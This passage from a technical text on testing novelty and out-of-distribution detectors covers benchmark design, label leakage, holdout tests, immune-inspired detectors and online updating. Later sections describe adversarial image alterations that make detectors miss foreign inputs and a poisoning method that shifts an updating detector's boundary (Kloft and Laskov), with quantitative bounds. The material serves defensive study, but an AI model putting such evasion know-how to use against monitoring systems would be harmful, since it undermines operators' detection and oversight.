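To measure a detection rate, researchers need foreign inputs, which they usually take from other datasets. They train a network on one collection of images, build a detector from the network, and test it on held-out images from that collection mixed with images from collections that have different classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes how the OpenOOD benchmark standardised this test. When CIFAR-10 is the normal set, the foreign images come from CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 other classes), TinyImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and pictures of places.

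Papers report the AUROC and usually a second figure called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Rozumnyi and colleagues count normal images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of foreign images missed at a 5% false alarm rate. If a paper counts foreign images as the positives, FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. The two figures can be very different. Suppose 90 of 100 foreign images score above every normal image and the other ten score below every normal image, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The detector misses 10% of the foreign images at a 5% false alarm rate, but it has to flag every normal image to catch 95% of the foreign ones.

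### Near and far cases

OpenOOD divides its foreign sets into near and far. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near sets as resembling the normal classes in meaning or appearance, and far sets as differing from them much more. For a network trained on dog breeds, an unseen breed is a near case and house numbers are a far case.

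Near cases are usually harder, but not always. *AOE* (2026) reports results for a simple detector that uses the highest class probability. Its AUROC is 0.88 on near sets and 0.91 on far ones when CIFAR-10 is the normal set, but 0.80 on near sets and 0.78 on far ones when CIFAR-100 is. Newer detectors that compare images with written labels show a wider gap. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.9997 on handwritten digits but 0.84 on CIFAR-10 images.

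Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the most recent large comparison on ImageNet. The table shows the share of foreign images missed at a 5% false alarm rate by ResNet-50, an older network, and by EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight networks tested. Each figure is for whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that foreign set.

| Foreign images | Case | Missed with ResNet-50 | Missed with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
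| Plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | Near | 80.2% | 65.0% |

The better network almost eliminated misses on plants but reduced misses on the mislabelled photographs by only about a fifth. Annotators marked 358 of those 655 photographs as showing a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed of the same animal. Rozumnyi and colleagues also used eight models to test a detector that matches images to the names of the normal classes. On average, it missed 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the rest.

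### Familiar images in the foreign set

Some of these miss rates are too high because the foreign sets include images of objects the network knows, and accepting those images was counted as a miss. The team that built NINCO drew 400 images from each of eleven popular foreign sets and removed every image that showed an ImageNet class. In several sets, fewer than half remained. When Rozumnyi and colleagues retested EVA02-L on the cleaned samples, the average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. It fell from 21.2% to 9.7% on textures and from 40.2% to 15.1% on the Species set.

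Many of the removed images must have looked unusual for ImageNet, however, even though they contained a familiar object. Cleaning removed 228 of the 400 Species images. If the detector had accepted 95% of those, as it does with normal images, the miss rate on the full set would have been about 61% instead of 40.2%. It is debatable whether a detector should accept such unusual images.

Labeling a whole trained class as foreign does more damage to a test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a near-case test on scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of a document classifier in 25 patterns, recorded how the classifier's features changed, and fitted a Gaussian to the records for normal documents. The test labeled memos as foreign, although the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's normal set included them. The AUROC was 0.326,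 worse than chance, because the detector correctly scored memos as familiar.

Balachandran then deleted the memos from both the training data and the normal set, retrained the classifier five times, and ran the test again. The average AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's ordinary features rose from 0.555 to 0.937, so this simpler detector was slightly better on the corrected test.

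Retraining changes the classifier as well as the normal set, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change mattered. In 20 further comparisons on image classifiers, Balachandran kept the classifier fixed and removed the supposedly foreign class only from the detector's normal set. The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included, and 0.81 to 1.00 without it.

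An audit of 24 standard pairings of image collections found no leak of this kind. Pairing two separate collections makes the mistake unlikely. The risk is greater when a builder creates a near-case test by splitting a single dataset, which may be the only way to get realistic near cases for a specialised system.

### Tuning and rankings

Researchers sometimes choose a detector's settings using the same foreign images on which they report its results. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a method in which a language model invents plausible foreign categories, and chose the prompt that worked best on their mislabelled photographs. With that prompt, the method missed 70.2% of those photographs, while a similar detector without invented categories missed 79.7%. On photographs of places, the method missed 66.9% with the same prompt, while the detector without invented categories missed only 58.7%. The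 researchers published the results for every prompt, but a reader who saw only the first comparison would expect the invented categories to improve detection everywhere.

Training on outliers can bias a test even if the training and test sets share no images. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 detector with outliers from TIN597, which is closely related to TinyImageNet but contains different images. The detector's AUROC was 0.9997 on TinyImageNet and 0.91 on CIFAR-100, although both are near cases. The higher score on TinyImageNet probably reflects its resemblance to the training outliers.

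Detector rankings also depend on which unfamiliar inputs are used in the test. In the comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), a detector called G-ODIN was the best on inputs very different from the normal data when CIFAR-100 was the normal set, but the worst on inputs similar to the normal data with every normal set.

Changing the normal set can matter just as much. The OpenOOD results collected in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cover four normal sets, all general photographs. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues used seventeen normal sets, including satellite images, line drawings and bird species, to test seven detectors that match images to class names. At a 5% false alarm rate, each detector missed more than 80% of foreign images on at least one normal set.

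De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to differences in what the detectors measure. Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best-fitting class name, and others measure how far that match stands out from the rest. With bird species as the normal set, a detector based on match strength missed 2% of foreign images, while one based on how far the match stands out missed 23%. A photograph of a bird probably matches many bird names well, so no single name stands out. On ImageNet, whose classes are more varied, the second kind of detector did better. Changing the underlying model also changed which detector did best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

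### What a sound test includes

A builder should choose foreign inputs that the system could plausibly meet, recorded with the same sensors. If the foreign images come from a different camera, the detector may succeed by detecting the change of camera. Someone then needs to check the chosen inputs for familiar content. If a foreign class came from the builder's own data, the builder has to remove it from the network's training data and the detector's normal set, then retrain the network and the detector.

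The inputs used for tuning should differ in kind from those used for the final test. For the pump, the builder could tune on valve faults and test on sensor faults. Splitting the valve faults randomly between tuning and testing would show only how well the detector recognises more valve faults. Hodge and colleagues call for separate verification data and independent testers before a safety-critical model goes into service. The same separation makes sense for the model's detector, because a developer who adjusts the detector after seeing the final results is tuning it on the test data.

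Testers should set the threshold using normal data, before anyone looks at the foreign scores. They can then report the miss rate for each foreign set at that threshold. If the detector is meant for several normal sets, De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting its result on the set where it performs worst. They also advise repeating the test whenever the normal data or the model changes.

The precision of a measured miss rate also depends on the number of foreign inputs. With n independent inputs, the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs and about 2 for Rozumnyi's 655. This covers only chance variation among inputs of the same kind, so testing on ten thousand pictures of flooded roads doesn't show how often a detector would miss freeway closures.

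A test on foreign inputs also needs a matching test for false alarms on unseen normal inputs.

### Inputs altered to look normal

An intruder or a fraudster can alter inputs to make them look normal. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measured how detection falls as foreign inputs become more like normal ones. The detector caught 61.5% of unaltered foreign inputs, 21.6% after a modest alteration and 4.1% after a larger one. Its average false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have missed the drop in detection. The experiment altered the inputs' features directly, and a real attacker might be unable to produce inputs with those features.

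Image researchers usually alter the picture itself. In the standard test, an algorithm may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice easily. These changes can make foreign images look normal to the detector or normal images look foreign. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a car that should slow down in fog. Altered images could stop the detector from noticing the fog, or make the car slow down on a clear road.

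The table gives the AUROC for three of the training methods compared for a CIFAR-10 detector. The unfamiliar inputs are CIFAR-100 images, which are similar to CIFAR-10, and images of house numbers, which are much less similar.

| Training | Foreign set | No alteration | Foreign images altered | Normal images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outliers | CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
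| Ordinary outliers | House numbers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Altered outliers (ATOM) | CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Altered outliers (ATOM) | House numbers | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Altered outliers and normal images (HALO) | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Altered outliers and normal images (HALO) | House numbers | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

An AUROC near 0 means that the detector rated almost every altered foreign image as more normal than the normal images. The ordinary detector's excellent results on house numbers did not reveal this weakness.

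HALO and ATOM are forms of adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered images. HALO trains the network to give an image and its altered copy nearly the same output. ATOM alters only the outliers, and it gives little protection against altered normal images. HALO alters both normal images and outliers, and it recovers much of the detection performance lost when either kind is altered.

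This protection makes detection worse on unaltered images. Averaged over six foreign sets, the AUROC on these images was 0.91 for HALO and 0.97 for the ordinary detector. Adversarial training also usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. The protection is weaker on harder problems. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, none of the methods that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 0.50 when both kinds of image were altered.

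### Smoothing a detector that is already trained

An operator can reduce the effect of an alteration without retraining the network. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) add random noise to each of 25 copies of an input and take the median of their scores. They also measure how much the scores vary, because noise tends to change the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones.

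With CIFAR-10 as the normal set and foreign images altered by up to 8 steps, four common detectors had AUROCs of 0.03–0.18. Smoothing raised these to 0.51–0.59, which is barely better than chance. When the alterations were half as large, smoothing raised the AUROCs from 0.23–0.44 to 0.70–0.75. Smoothing requires 25 passes through the network for each decision, which may be too slow for a vehicle, and adding more noise reduces detection on unaltered images.

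These results may also be optimistic, because Stoica and colleagues designed the alterations to fool the original scores, not the smoothed ones. An opponent who knows about the smoothing could probably design more effective ones.

### What certificates guarantee

A test against one attack can't rule out a stronger one. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, therefore distinguish measured results from the worst case. If s is the novelty score, x a random normal input and z a random foreign one, the worst-case AUROC is

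P( min s(z′) > s(x) ),

where the minimum is over every altered version z′ within a distance ε of z. For a large network, nobody can compute this minimum exactly. An attack may not find the lowest possible score, so the AUROC it produces is at or above the worst case. A certificate proves that the score can't fall below some level, which gives an AUROC at or below the worst case.

One way to obtain a certificate is to track the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained detectors to be certified this way. Tripling the allowed change on CIFAR-10 reduced their guaranteed AUROC only moderately. But the ranges widen as they pass through the layers, and Franco and colleagues report that these loose bounds reduce accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost)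 for free* (2021) avoided most of that loss by certifying a separate network that only distinguishes normal from foreign images, and combining it with an ordinary classifier. Franco and colleagues object that this design still needs foreign images for training and does not scale well to larger networks.

Smoothing can also provide a certificate for any classifier. Franco and colleagues average the classifier's output over copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that an alteration of length d, measured as Euclidean distance across all the pixel values, can raise the averaged confidence by at most about 0.8 × d/σ. This limits how normal an alteration can make a foreign image appear to a detector that uses the averaged confidence.

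Suppose σ is 0.25 and the averaged confidence on a foreign image is 0.60. An alteration of length 0.063 can raise that confidence to at most about 0.80. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255 gives an alteration of length 1.74, more than 27 times as long. At that length, the formula allows any confidence up to 1, so it guarantees nothing. Franco and colleagues add that the guarantee is only probabilistic in practice, because the operator has to estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies, and a reliable estimate needs many of them.

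*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) judged that certified defences could not compete with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8 steps. *Position* (2025) explains that smoothing certificates also cover only small additions to the input. Photographing the same object from another angle changes most pixels by much more, so the certificate doesn't apply.

There is less evidence for intrusion detectors. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed detector based on a language model against fixed attacks. In every comparison, the detector withstood the attacks more often than its certificate guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes the large gap to a conservative certificate, calculated from 200 noisy samples. The attacks may also have been weak, since the testers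 designed them against a different model. The extra 30 points may therefore not hold against an intruder who studies the detector itself.

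## Testing with part of the normal data left out, and repairing the gaps

To test how a detector treats unseen normal inputs, a builder can withhold part of the normal data, rebuild the detector from the rest, set a new threshold, and run the detector on the withheld part. The share it flags is the false alarm rate on normal inputs missing from the normal set. The builder also runs the rebuilt detector on foreign inputs, because a detector can easily raise fewer false alarms by accepting more inputs of every kind, including foreign ones.

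Loosening a model so that it accepts unseen normal inputs can make it accept foreign inputs too. Suppose the pump's log contains light-load readings around (3, 3) and heavy-load readings near (7, 3), and the builder withholds the heavy-load ones. A circle of radius 1.5 around (3, 3) flags all the withheld readings. A circle of radius 4.5 accepts them, but it has nine times the area and also accepts readings near (5, 6), which in this example come from a cracked valve. The valve readings are closer to (3, 3) than the heavy-load readings are, so any circle centered there that accepts the heavy-load readings also accepts the valve readings.

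### Removing normal records at random

Stibor ran a simple version of this test on the Biomedical data set, which has four measurements for each blood sample and identifies which samples came from carriers of a rare genetic disorder. After he dropped 15 incomplete records, 127 normal samples and 67 carriers remained. He built detectors from all the normal samples, a random half and a random quarter, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The V-detector figures come from Ji and Dasgupta's own experiments. Each cell below gives the share of carriers flagged, then the share of normal samples flagged.

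| Method | All normal samples used | Half used | Quarter used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example stored, radius 0.05 | 88.1% / 0% | 91.2% / 23.8% | 93.9% / 48.4% |
| Every example stored, radius 0.13 | 44.8% / 0% | 50.7% / 1.9% | 59.4% / 5.1% |
| V-detector, radius 0.05 | 40.5% / 0% | 42.9% / 1.1% | 58.0% / 2.6% |
| One-class support vector machine (linear, ν = 0.1) | 74.6% / 10.2% | 75.1% / 10.5% | 74.2% / 12.3% |

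As in Stibor's network test, the false alarm rates for the first three rows are too low because the test included the training samples, which neither method can flag. Of the withheld samples alone, the program that stored every example, with radius 0.05, flagged about 48% when it had half the data and about 65% when it had a quarter. V-detector flagged about 2% and 3.5%.

Testing on training samples can also lead a builder to choose the wrong radius. Stibor got perfect results with a radius of 0.01 or 0.02 when every normal sample was stored. The best balance came at 0.06 when half the samples were stored, and at 0.09 when a quarter were. A builder who relied on the complete data would have chosen a radius that flags even more unseen normal samples than 0.05 does.

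Removing three-quarters of the normal data raised the detection rate of the program that stored every example from 88% to 94%, because the program flagged more inputs of every kind, including normal ones. The higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that the program got better at telling unfamiliar inputs from normal ones.

V-detector had low false alarm rates, but its detection rate was only 41% to 58%. Storing every example with a radius of 0.13 gave a similar trade-off, although V-detector had about half as many false alarms when both used a quarter of the data. V-detector may be less tolerant of missing normal data in other datasets. In the iris experiment, with half the virginica flowers as the normal set, it flagged 13.2% of all virginica flowers, or about 26% of the withheld ones.

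The support vector machine's results barely changed. It flagged about a tenth of the normal samples even with complete data, and a random quarter of the samples still covered roughly the same region. This is reassuring about small samples, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if a whole kind of patient were missing, because random removal keeps some patients of every common kind.

### Withholding a whole class or condition

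To imitate a missing season, machine or hospital, the builder has to withhold all the data from it. *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) trains a model on normal operation from some engines and tests whether it accepts normal operation from others. A random split of the readings would be a much easier test, because readings from every engine would appear in both parts and a model could do well by memorising individual engines.

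*Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) tested the effect of missing categories in graph data, where items are linked to each other, as bank accounts are by payments. Adding normal categories that were absent from training consistently and significantly reduced performance on five real data sets. It also made familiar normal items harder to recognise. Detectors for graphs usually combine each item's features with those of its neighbours, so an unfamiliar but normal account can make the familiar accounts it pays look suspicious.

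In medicine, the unseen condition may be a new scanner. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) lists imaging procedures, differences between institutions and the mix of patients among the causes of shift in medical images. If an unfamiliar scanner takes an image of a healthy lung, the image's features may lie far from the stored ones.

Suppose a builder has normal scans from five hospitals and rebuilds the detector five times, leaving out a different hospital each time. The detectors wrongly flag 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 38% of the scans from the hospital left out. The average is 12%, but the 38% matters more to the operator of a sixth hospital. If the six hospitals are exchangeable, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of being harder than all the others. Five hospitals are therefore too few to rule out a false-alarm rate above 38%, even if each supplies thousands of scans.

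A builder with road images from sunshine, rain and fog can use the same procedure by leaving the foggy images out of training, then checking whether the detector flags ordinary cars in them. If the detector uses features from a trained network, the builder should also retrain that network without the foggy images, because it may have learned features from them that make fog look familiar.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, withholding can't reveal conditions that nobody recorded. A detector that tolerates unseen fog may still flag every snowy road.

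Standard benchmarks can understate the harm from these false alarms. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) points out that its medical test collections often contain far more foreign images than normal ones, while a model in a clinic mostly receives normal ones. It therefore reports a combined score that falls if a detector recognises either kind poorly, and warns that false alarms can make a clinical system hard to use.

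### Rare normal inputs and small groups

Even a class included in the normal data can cause false alarms if it has too few examples. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, describe two errors that occur when a few classes dominate the training data. Detectors mistake images from rare classes for foreign ones, and accept foreign images as members of common classes. Raising the threshold to protect the rare classes would make the second error more frequent.

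Anudeep and Sundaresan explain why this affects most kinds of detector. A network trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and unreliable on rare ones, so low confidence is a poor sign that an image is foreign. Distance-based detectors have too few examples of a rare class to estimate its shape, and the network's features for that class tend to become more like those of common classes. Methods that suppress unusual activity inside the network may remove the weak signals that identify a rare class.

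Their own system combines three classifiers, tuned respectively for common classes, rare classes and an even balance, with a fourth component trained to recognise outliers. It reduced the average FPR95 by 8%, 13% and 37% on three medical collections. The outlier component has the same limitation as outlier exposure. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) instead links related images in a graph, so that the system can use information from several images to assess one.

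A builder can also train a separate model for a rare class. Sohrab and Raitoharju (2020), in *Boosting Rare Benthic Macroinvertebrates Taxa Identification with One-Class Classification*, tried this on images of small animals that live on the beds of rivers and lakes. Their neural network correctly identified 87% of all test images, but only 16 of the 350 images of one rare species, *Capnopsis schilleri*. They then trained a one-class classifier on that species alone and sent every image it accepted to a human expert. The classifier found 247 of the 350 images.

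The experts would have had to check 3,573 of the 92,685 test images, and about 93% of those they checked would have shown other species. That may still be worthwhile for a biologist who would otherwise check every image. The same kind of model did worse on another rare species, accepting 11,178 images and finding 28 of the species' 50. The sample of 350 images may also include as few as seven animals, because up to 50 images can show the same one.

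When the inputs come from people, a small group can suffer most of the false alarms. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a group that the detector flags 2% of the time, and 10% belong to a group that it flags 32% of the time. The overall false alarm rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

The detector meets a 5% target, but it flags the smaller group 16 times as often. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the average over all normal inputs.

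The builder can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which takes at least 19 normal examples per group for a 5% false alarm rate. This equalises the false alarm rates, but the smaller group's higher threshold also lets more foreign inputs through. Its patients would get fewer unnecessary checks but more missed errors. Fixing both problems requires a better model of that group, which probably means collecting more data from it.

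### Whether negative selection can learn from a subset

The immune system also works from an incomplete normal set. While developing in the thymus, each T cell encounters an estimated 1,000 to 100,000 of the body's own peptides (short fragments of protein), but the body has at least ten times as many. In *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) used a computer model to ask whether the T cells that survive selection could still react less to the body's unseen peptides than to foreign ones. Unlike Stibor, they tested only on strings they had not used for selection.

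Wortel and colleagues began with languages. Their normal training set was up to 800 six-letter strings from *Moby Dick*. They started with all 387 million possible six-character strings as detectors (again meaning single stored patterns). A detector matched a string if the two agreed in at least three neighbouring positions. The researchers deleted every detector that matched a training string, then counted how many of the remaining detectors matched each of 50 unseen English strings and 50 strings in Xhosa, a South African language.

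After training on 500 strings, about one page of text, most of the strings with the highest counts were Xhosa. English reuses the same letter combinations, so deleting detectors that matched the training strings also removed many that matched other English strings. This effect disappeared when a match required all six letters, because each detector then matched only one string. When a match required only one letter, strings from both languages shared the same detectors, and selection often deleted every detector.

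The result also depended on how different the languages were. Medieval English was harder to separate from modern English than Xhosa was. The model could not separate *Moby Dick* from the English Bible, which is the desired result if all English text counts as normal.

The experiment measured a ranking, not a false alarm rate. Many surviving detectors still matched unseen English strings, so a system that raised an alarm at any match would have produced many false alarms. To avoid them, it would need a threshold on the number of matches, which Textor's program counts.

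Distinguishing the body's own peptides from foreign ones proved much harder. Wortel and colleagues used the six central positions of each peptide and required four neighbouring matches, which gave their simulated T cells realistic selectivity. Even after training on large random sets of human peptides, the model separated unseen human peptides from HIV peptides only slightly. Most HIV peptides resembled human peptides more than they resembled other HIV peptides. Results for seven other pathogens were similarly weak.

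Choosing the training peptides more carefully substantially improved the separation from HIV. A random set contains many similar peptides that delete the same detectors, and it misses unusual peptides, so the detectors that react to those survive. Wortel and colleagues computed sets that deleted as many different self-reactive detectors as possible. A simpler rule that favoured peptides with rare amino acids also improved the separation. An engineer could apply the same idea by storing fewer near-identical video frames and more unusual ones.

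One control experiment suggests that a monitor would gain less from training on unusual examples than the model did. Wortel and colleagues set aside a random sample of human peptides, labelled them "foreign", and chose training sets from the rest. As expected, models trained on random sets could not separate the "foreign" peptides from the unseen normal ones, but models trained on sets rich in rare amino acids could. Both groups came from the same human peptides, so the difference must have come from which peptides were left for testing. Moving the unusual peptides into the training set left mostly common ones among the unseen normal peptides, while the "foreign" sample kept its unusual members. In a deployed system, unusual normal inputs would keep arriving even after some had been stored.

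### Adding confirmed false alarms

If somebody investigates an alarm and finds the input acceptable, the obvious repair is to add that input to the normal set. A nearest-neighbour system then accepts it and others close to it. Repairing a set of negative-selection detectors takes more care. The V-detector sphere described earlier, centred on (8, 7) with a radius of 4.5, covers the pump's heavy-load reading at (7, 3). Deleting the sphere would stop the false alarm but could leave real faults near (8, 7) undetected. Recalculating the radius with (7, 3) in the normal set reduces it to 3.6, so the sphere excludes the heavy-load reading but still covers most of the original region.

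One confirmed reading rarely covers a whole condition. If heavy load produces readings from 6 to 8 on the first axis, adding (7, 3) with a tolerance radius of 0.5 still leaves false alarms at both ends of that range. The builder can estimate how many more examples are needed by withholding some of the new heavy-load readings and repeating the test. The builder also needs to recalibrate the threshold on inputs not added to the normal set.

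When an operator mistakenly confirms a fault as normal, adding it to the normal set hides later faults of the same kind. In the earlier example, 95 of the 10,094 alarms a day were real. An operator who dismissed every alarm as normal would be right 99% of the time but would add 95 foreign inputs to the normal set each day.

Sometimes the definition of normal becomes stricter, and the builder has to remove examples. A factory might decide that a blemish it used to accept is now a defect. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) provides a test for this change. In its version for grid images, the training set contains only the original normal images, and the test set includes artificial blemishes that the detector should now flag.

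### Detector lifetimes and human confirmation

Hofmeyr's network system, which used 49-bit connection records, had several mechanisms for coping with what its designers called "incomplete self sets". Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Immunity by Design* describes how the system worked on a network of 50 computers, each with 100 detectors.

1. Each new random detector goes through negative selection against current traffic for a trial period.
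2. A detector that survives starts counting matches. It raises an alarm only when the count passes an activation threshold, set to 10 in the tests, and the count falls back towards zero over time.
3. After an alarm, the system waits a day for an email from a person confirming a real anomaly. If no email arrives, it deletes the detector.
4. A confirmed detector can become a memory detector, which lasts indefinitely and needs only one match to raise an alarm. Other detectors die at the end of a fixed lifetime, and new random ones replace them.

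The activation threshold keeps an occasional new connection from raising an alarm, but an attack spread over many computers might never match any one detector ten times. Hofmeyr and Forrest therefore lowered a computer's threshold by one whenever a detector on it went from zero matches to one. The threshold later returned to its usual value.

The detectors were trained on 43 days of traffic and tested on the next seven. The test week contained 137 kinds of connection that had not appeared before. Each occurred about four times, so they made up about 0.3% of the week's 183,000 connections. Flagging every occurrence of these new kinds would have caused 78 false alarms a day. The detectors alone caused 74, the activation threshold reduced this to 8, and human confirmation reduced it to 4.

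The system also detected all eight intrusions in the test (seven real and one simulated) when each computer used its own permutation mask, and seven of them without masks. In a separate simulation, it kept its memory detectors from the simulated intrusion and recognised 76% of the same intrusion's foreign connections three months later.

These results show that a few simple mechanisms can keep many unseen normal inputs from causing false alarms while still detecting the attacks. But Hofmeyr and Forrest had removed web and file-transfer servers from the data because those servers constantly contact new computers and have no stable normal pattern. This made the remaining traffic unusually easy to describe. They also assumed that the person never confirmed a false alarm by mistake.

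The system is designed to ask people to confirm real attacks rather than report false alarms, because an attacker who could send false-alarm reports could teach it to ignore an attack. Confirming attacks is also less work, since they are rarer than false alarms. However, the system treats a lack of confirmation as evidence that nothing was wrong, so if the administrator is away for the weekend, it deletes the detectors that found an intrusion.

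Detectors have limited lifetimes, and each replacement goes through its trial period on current connections, so the system can follow changes in normal traffic. Hofmeyr and Forrest recognised that an attack during a trial could delete useful detectors, but considered this a small loss because attacks are rare and other detectors would remain. That argument is weaker for a quiet intrusion that lasts for months, because the original detectors eventually expire and the intrusion's traffic eliminates any replacements that match it.

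*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) reviews later tests of these mechanisms. Balthrop and colleagues found that steadily replacing detectors handled gradual change and that activation thresholds reduced false alarms. Kim and Bentley's related system, DynamiCS, learned normal behaviour from small subsets of data presented one at a time. Its memory detectors caused many false alarms when new kinds of normal data arrived, and deleting the detectors that matched those data greatly reduced the false alarms. The tests used only small data sets, and this repair works only if the new data really are normal.

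### Tracking gradual change

Other detectors can follow change by updating their model as inputs arrive. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for tabular data. A model that never updates raises false alarms on valid new variations, but one that updates on every input also learns from anomalies. The paper's method updates only on inputs that appear low-risk.

If the selection relies on the detector's own novelty scores, it favours gradual changes over sudden ones. An updating pump detector would add the readings from a slow rise in pressure to its model, because each new reading falls just inside the accepted region. A fault that develops slowly could therefore enter the model without anyone checking it. The detector would exclude the first heavy-load readings because they lie far outside the region, so a person would still have to confirm that they are normal.

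### How far an attacker can move the boundary

When a detector is updated with new inputs, an attacker can send ones that it accepts but that gradually shift the range of inputs it accepts. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such poisoning can move the centre of a simple detector. This detector accepts any input within a distance r of a centre c, which is the mean of the training data, and then updates the centre.

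The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input, the target, which lies outside the region. The best method is to send an input on the edge of the region, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts it and moves its centre slightly towards the target, and the attacker repeats the process from the new edge. Let D be the total movement of the centre in units of r, n the number of training inputs at the start, and i the number of inputs the attacker has sent.

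If the detector gives every past input equal weight forever, each new one matters less, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector instead keeps a fixed effective memory of n inputs, each attack input moves the centre by r/n, and

D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs at least 147,000 inputs to move the centre by five radii if the detector keeps all past data, but only 5,000 if its memory has a fixed size. Keeping all the data is safer against poisoning, but it also makes the detector slow to learn a legitimate change.

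Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule that replaces the stored input most similar to the new one. The model still moved in proportion to the number of attack inputs, although this rule might seem likely to preserve variety and resist the attack. They tested it on real web requests, with 250 requests in memory and one attack from each of 20 classes. An attacker who controlled all new traffic needed at most about 88 requests to get any of the attacks accepted.

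Normal traffic makes poisoning harder because it pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs and normal users supply the rest, with an average at the original centre. In a detector with a fixed memory, each input moves the centre on average by ν/n radii towards the target and by (1 − ν)D/n radii back. These movements balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected movement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. To get an input two radii from the centre accepted, the attacker has to move the centre by one radius, which requires half the traffic. The limit gives less protection against inputs just outside the boundary. Moving the centre by 0.2 radii takes only about 17% of the traffic, which may be easy to supply on a quiet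 server.

This calculation assumes that the detector always accepts normal inputs. In practice, as the centre moves, normal inputs on the far side fall outside the region and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the system restores a safe earlier model and temporarily stops updating. The expected movement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

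For ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before. The safeguard can stop the system from adapting when normal conditions really change. The first snowfall could push the false alarm rate above the limit, and the system would then restore its summer model instead of learning winter conditions.

A slow fault can do more than such an attacker, because it may affect every reading. With ν = 1, there are no normal inputs to pull the centre back, so the limit disappears. Suppose a pump sensor normally reads about 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, and a fault raises the reading by 0.001 a minute. A detector takes one reading a minute, moves its centre 1/1,000 of the way towards each reading, and accepts anything within 1.5 of the centre. The centre never lags more than about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 behind the reading, so the sensor reaches the top of its scale in under five days without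 triggering an alarm.

A second copy of the detector with its centre fixed at 3 would raise an alarm after about 25 hours, when the reading passed 4.5. It would also raise the alarm if a planned increase in load caused the rise, so an engineer would have to find the cause before moving the centre.

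## Deciding what an alarm triggers and whether the whole system is safer

A novelty detector makes a system safer only if the response to its alarms prevents more harm than it causes. An engineer may have days to investigate a drifting pump sensor, but a car approaching a closed lane has only seconds to react. The builder therefore has to choose the response along with the detector.

### Possible responses and what they need

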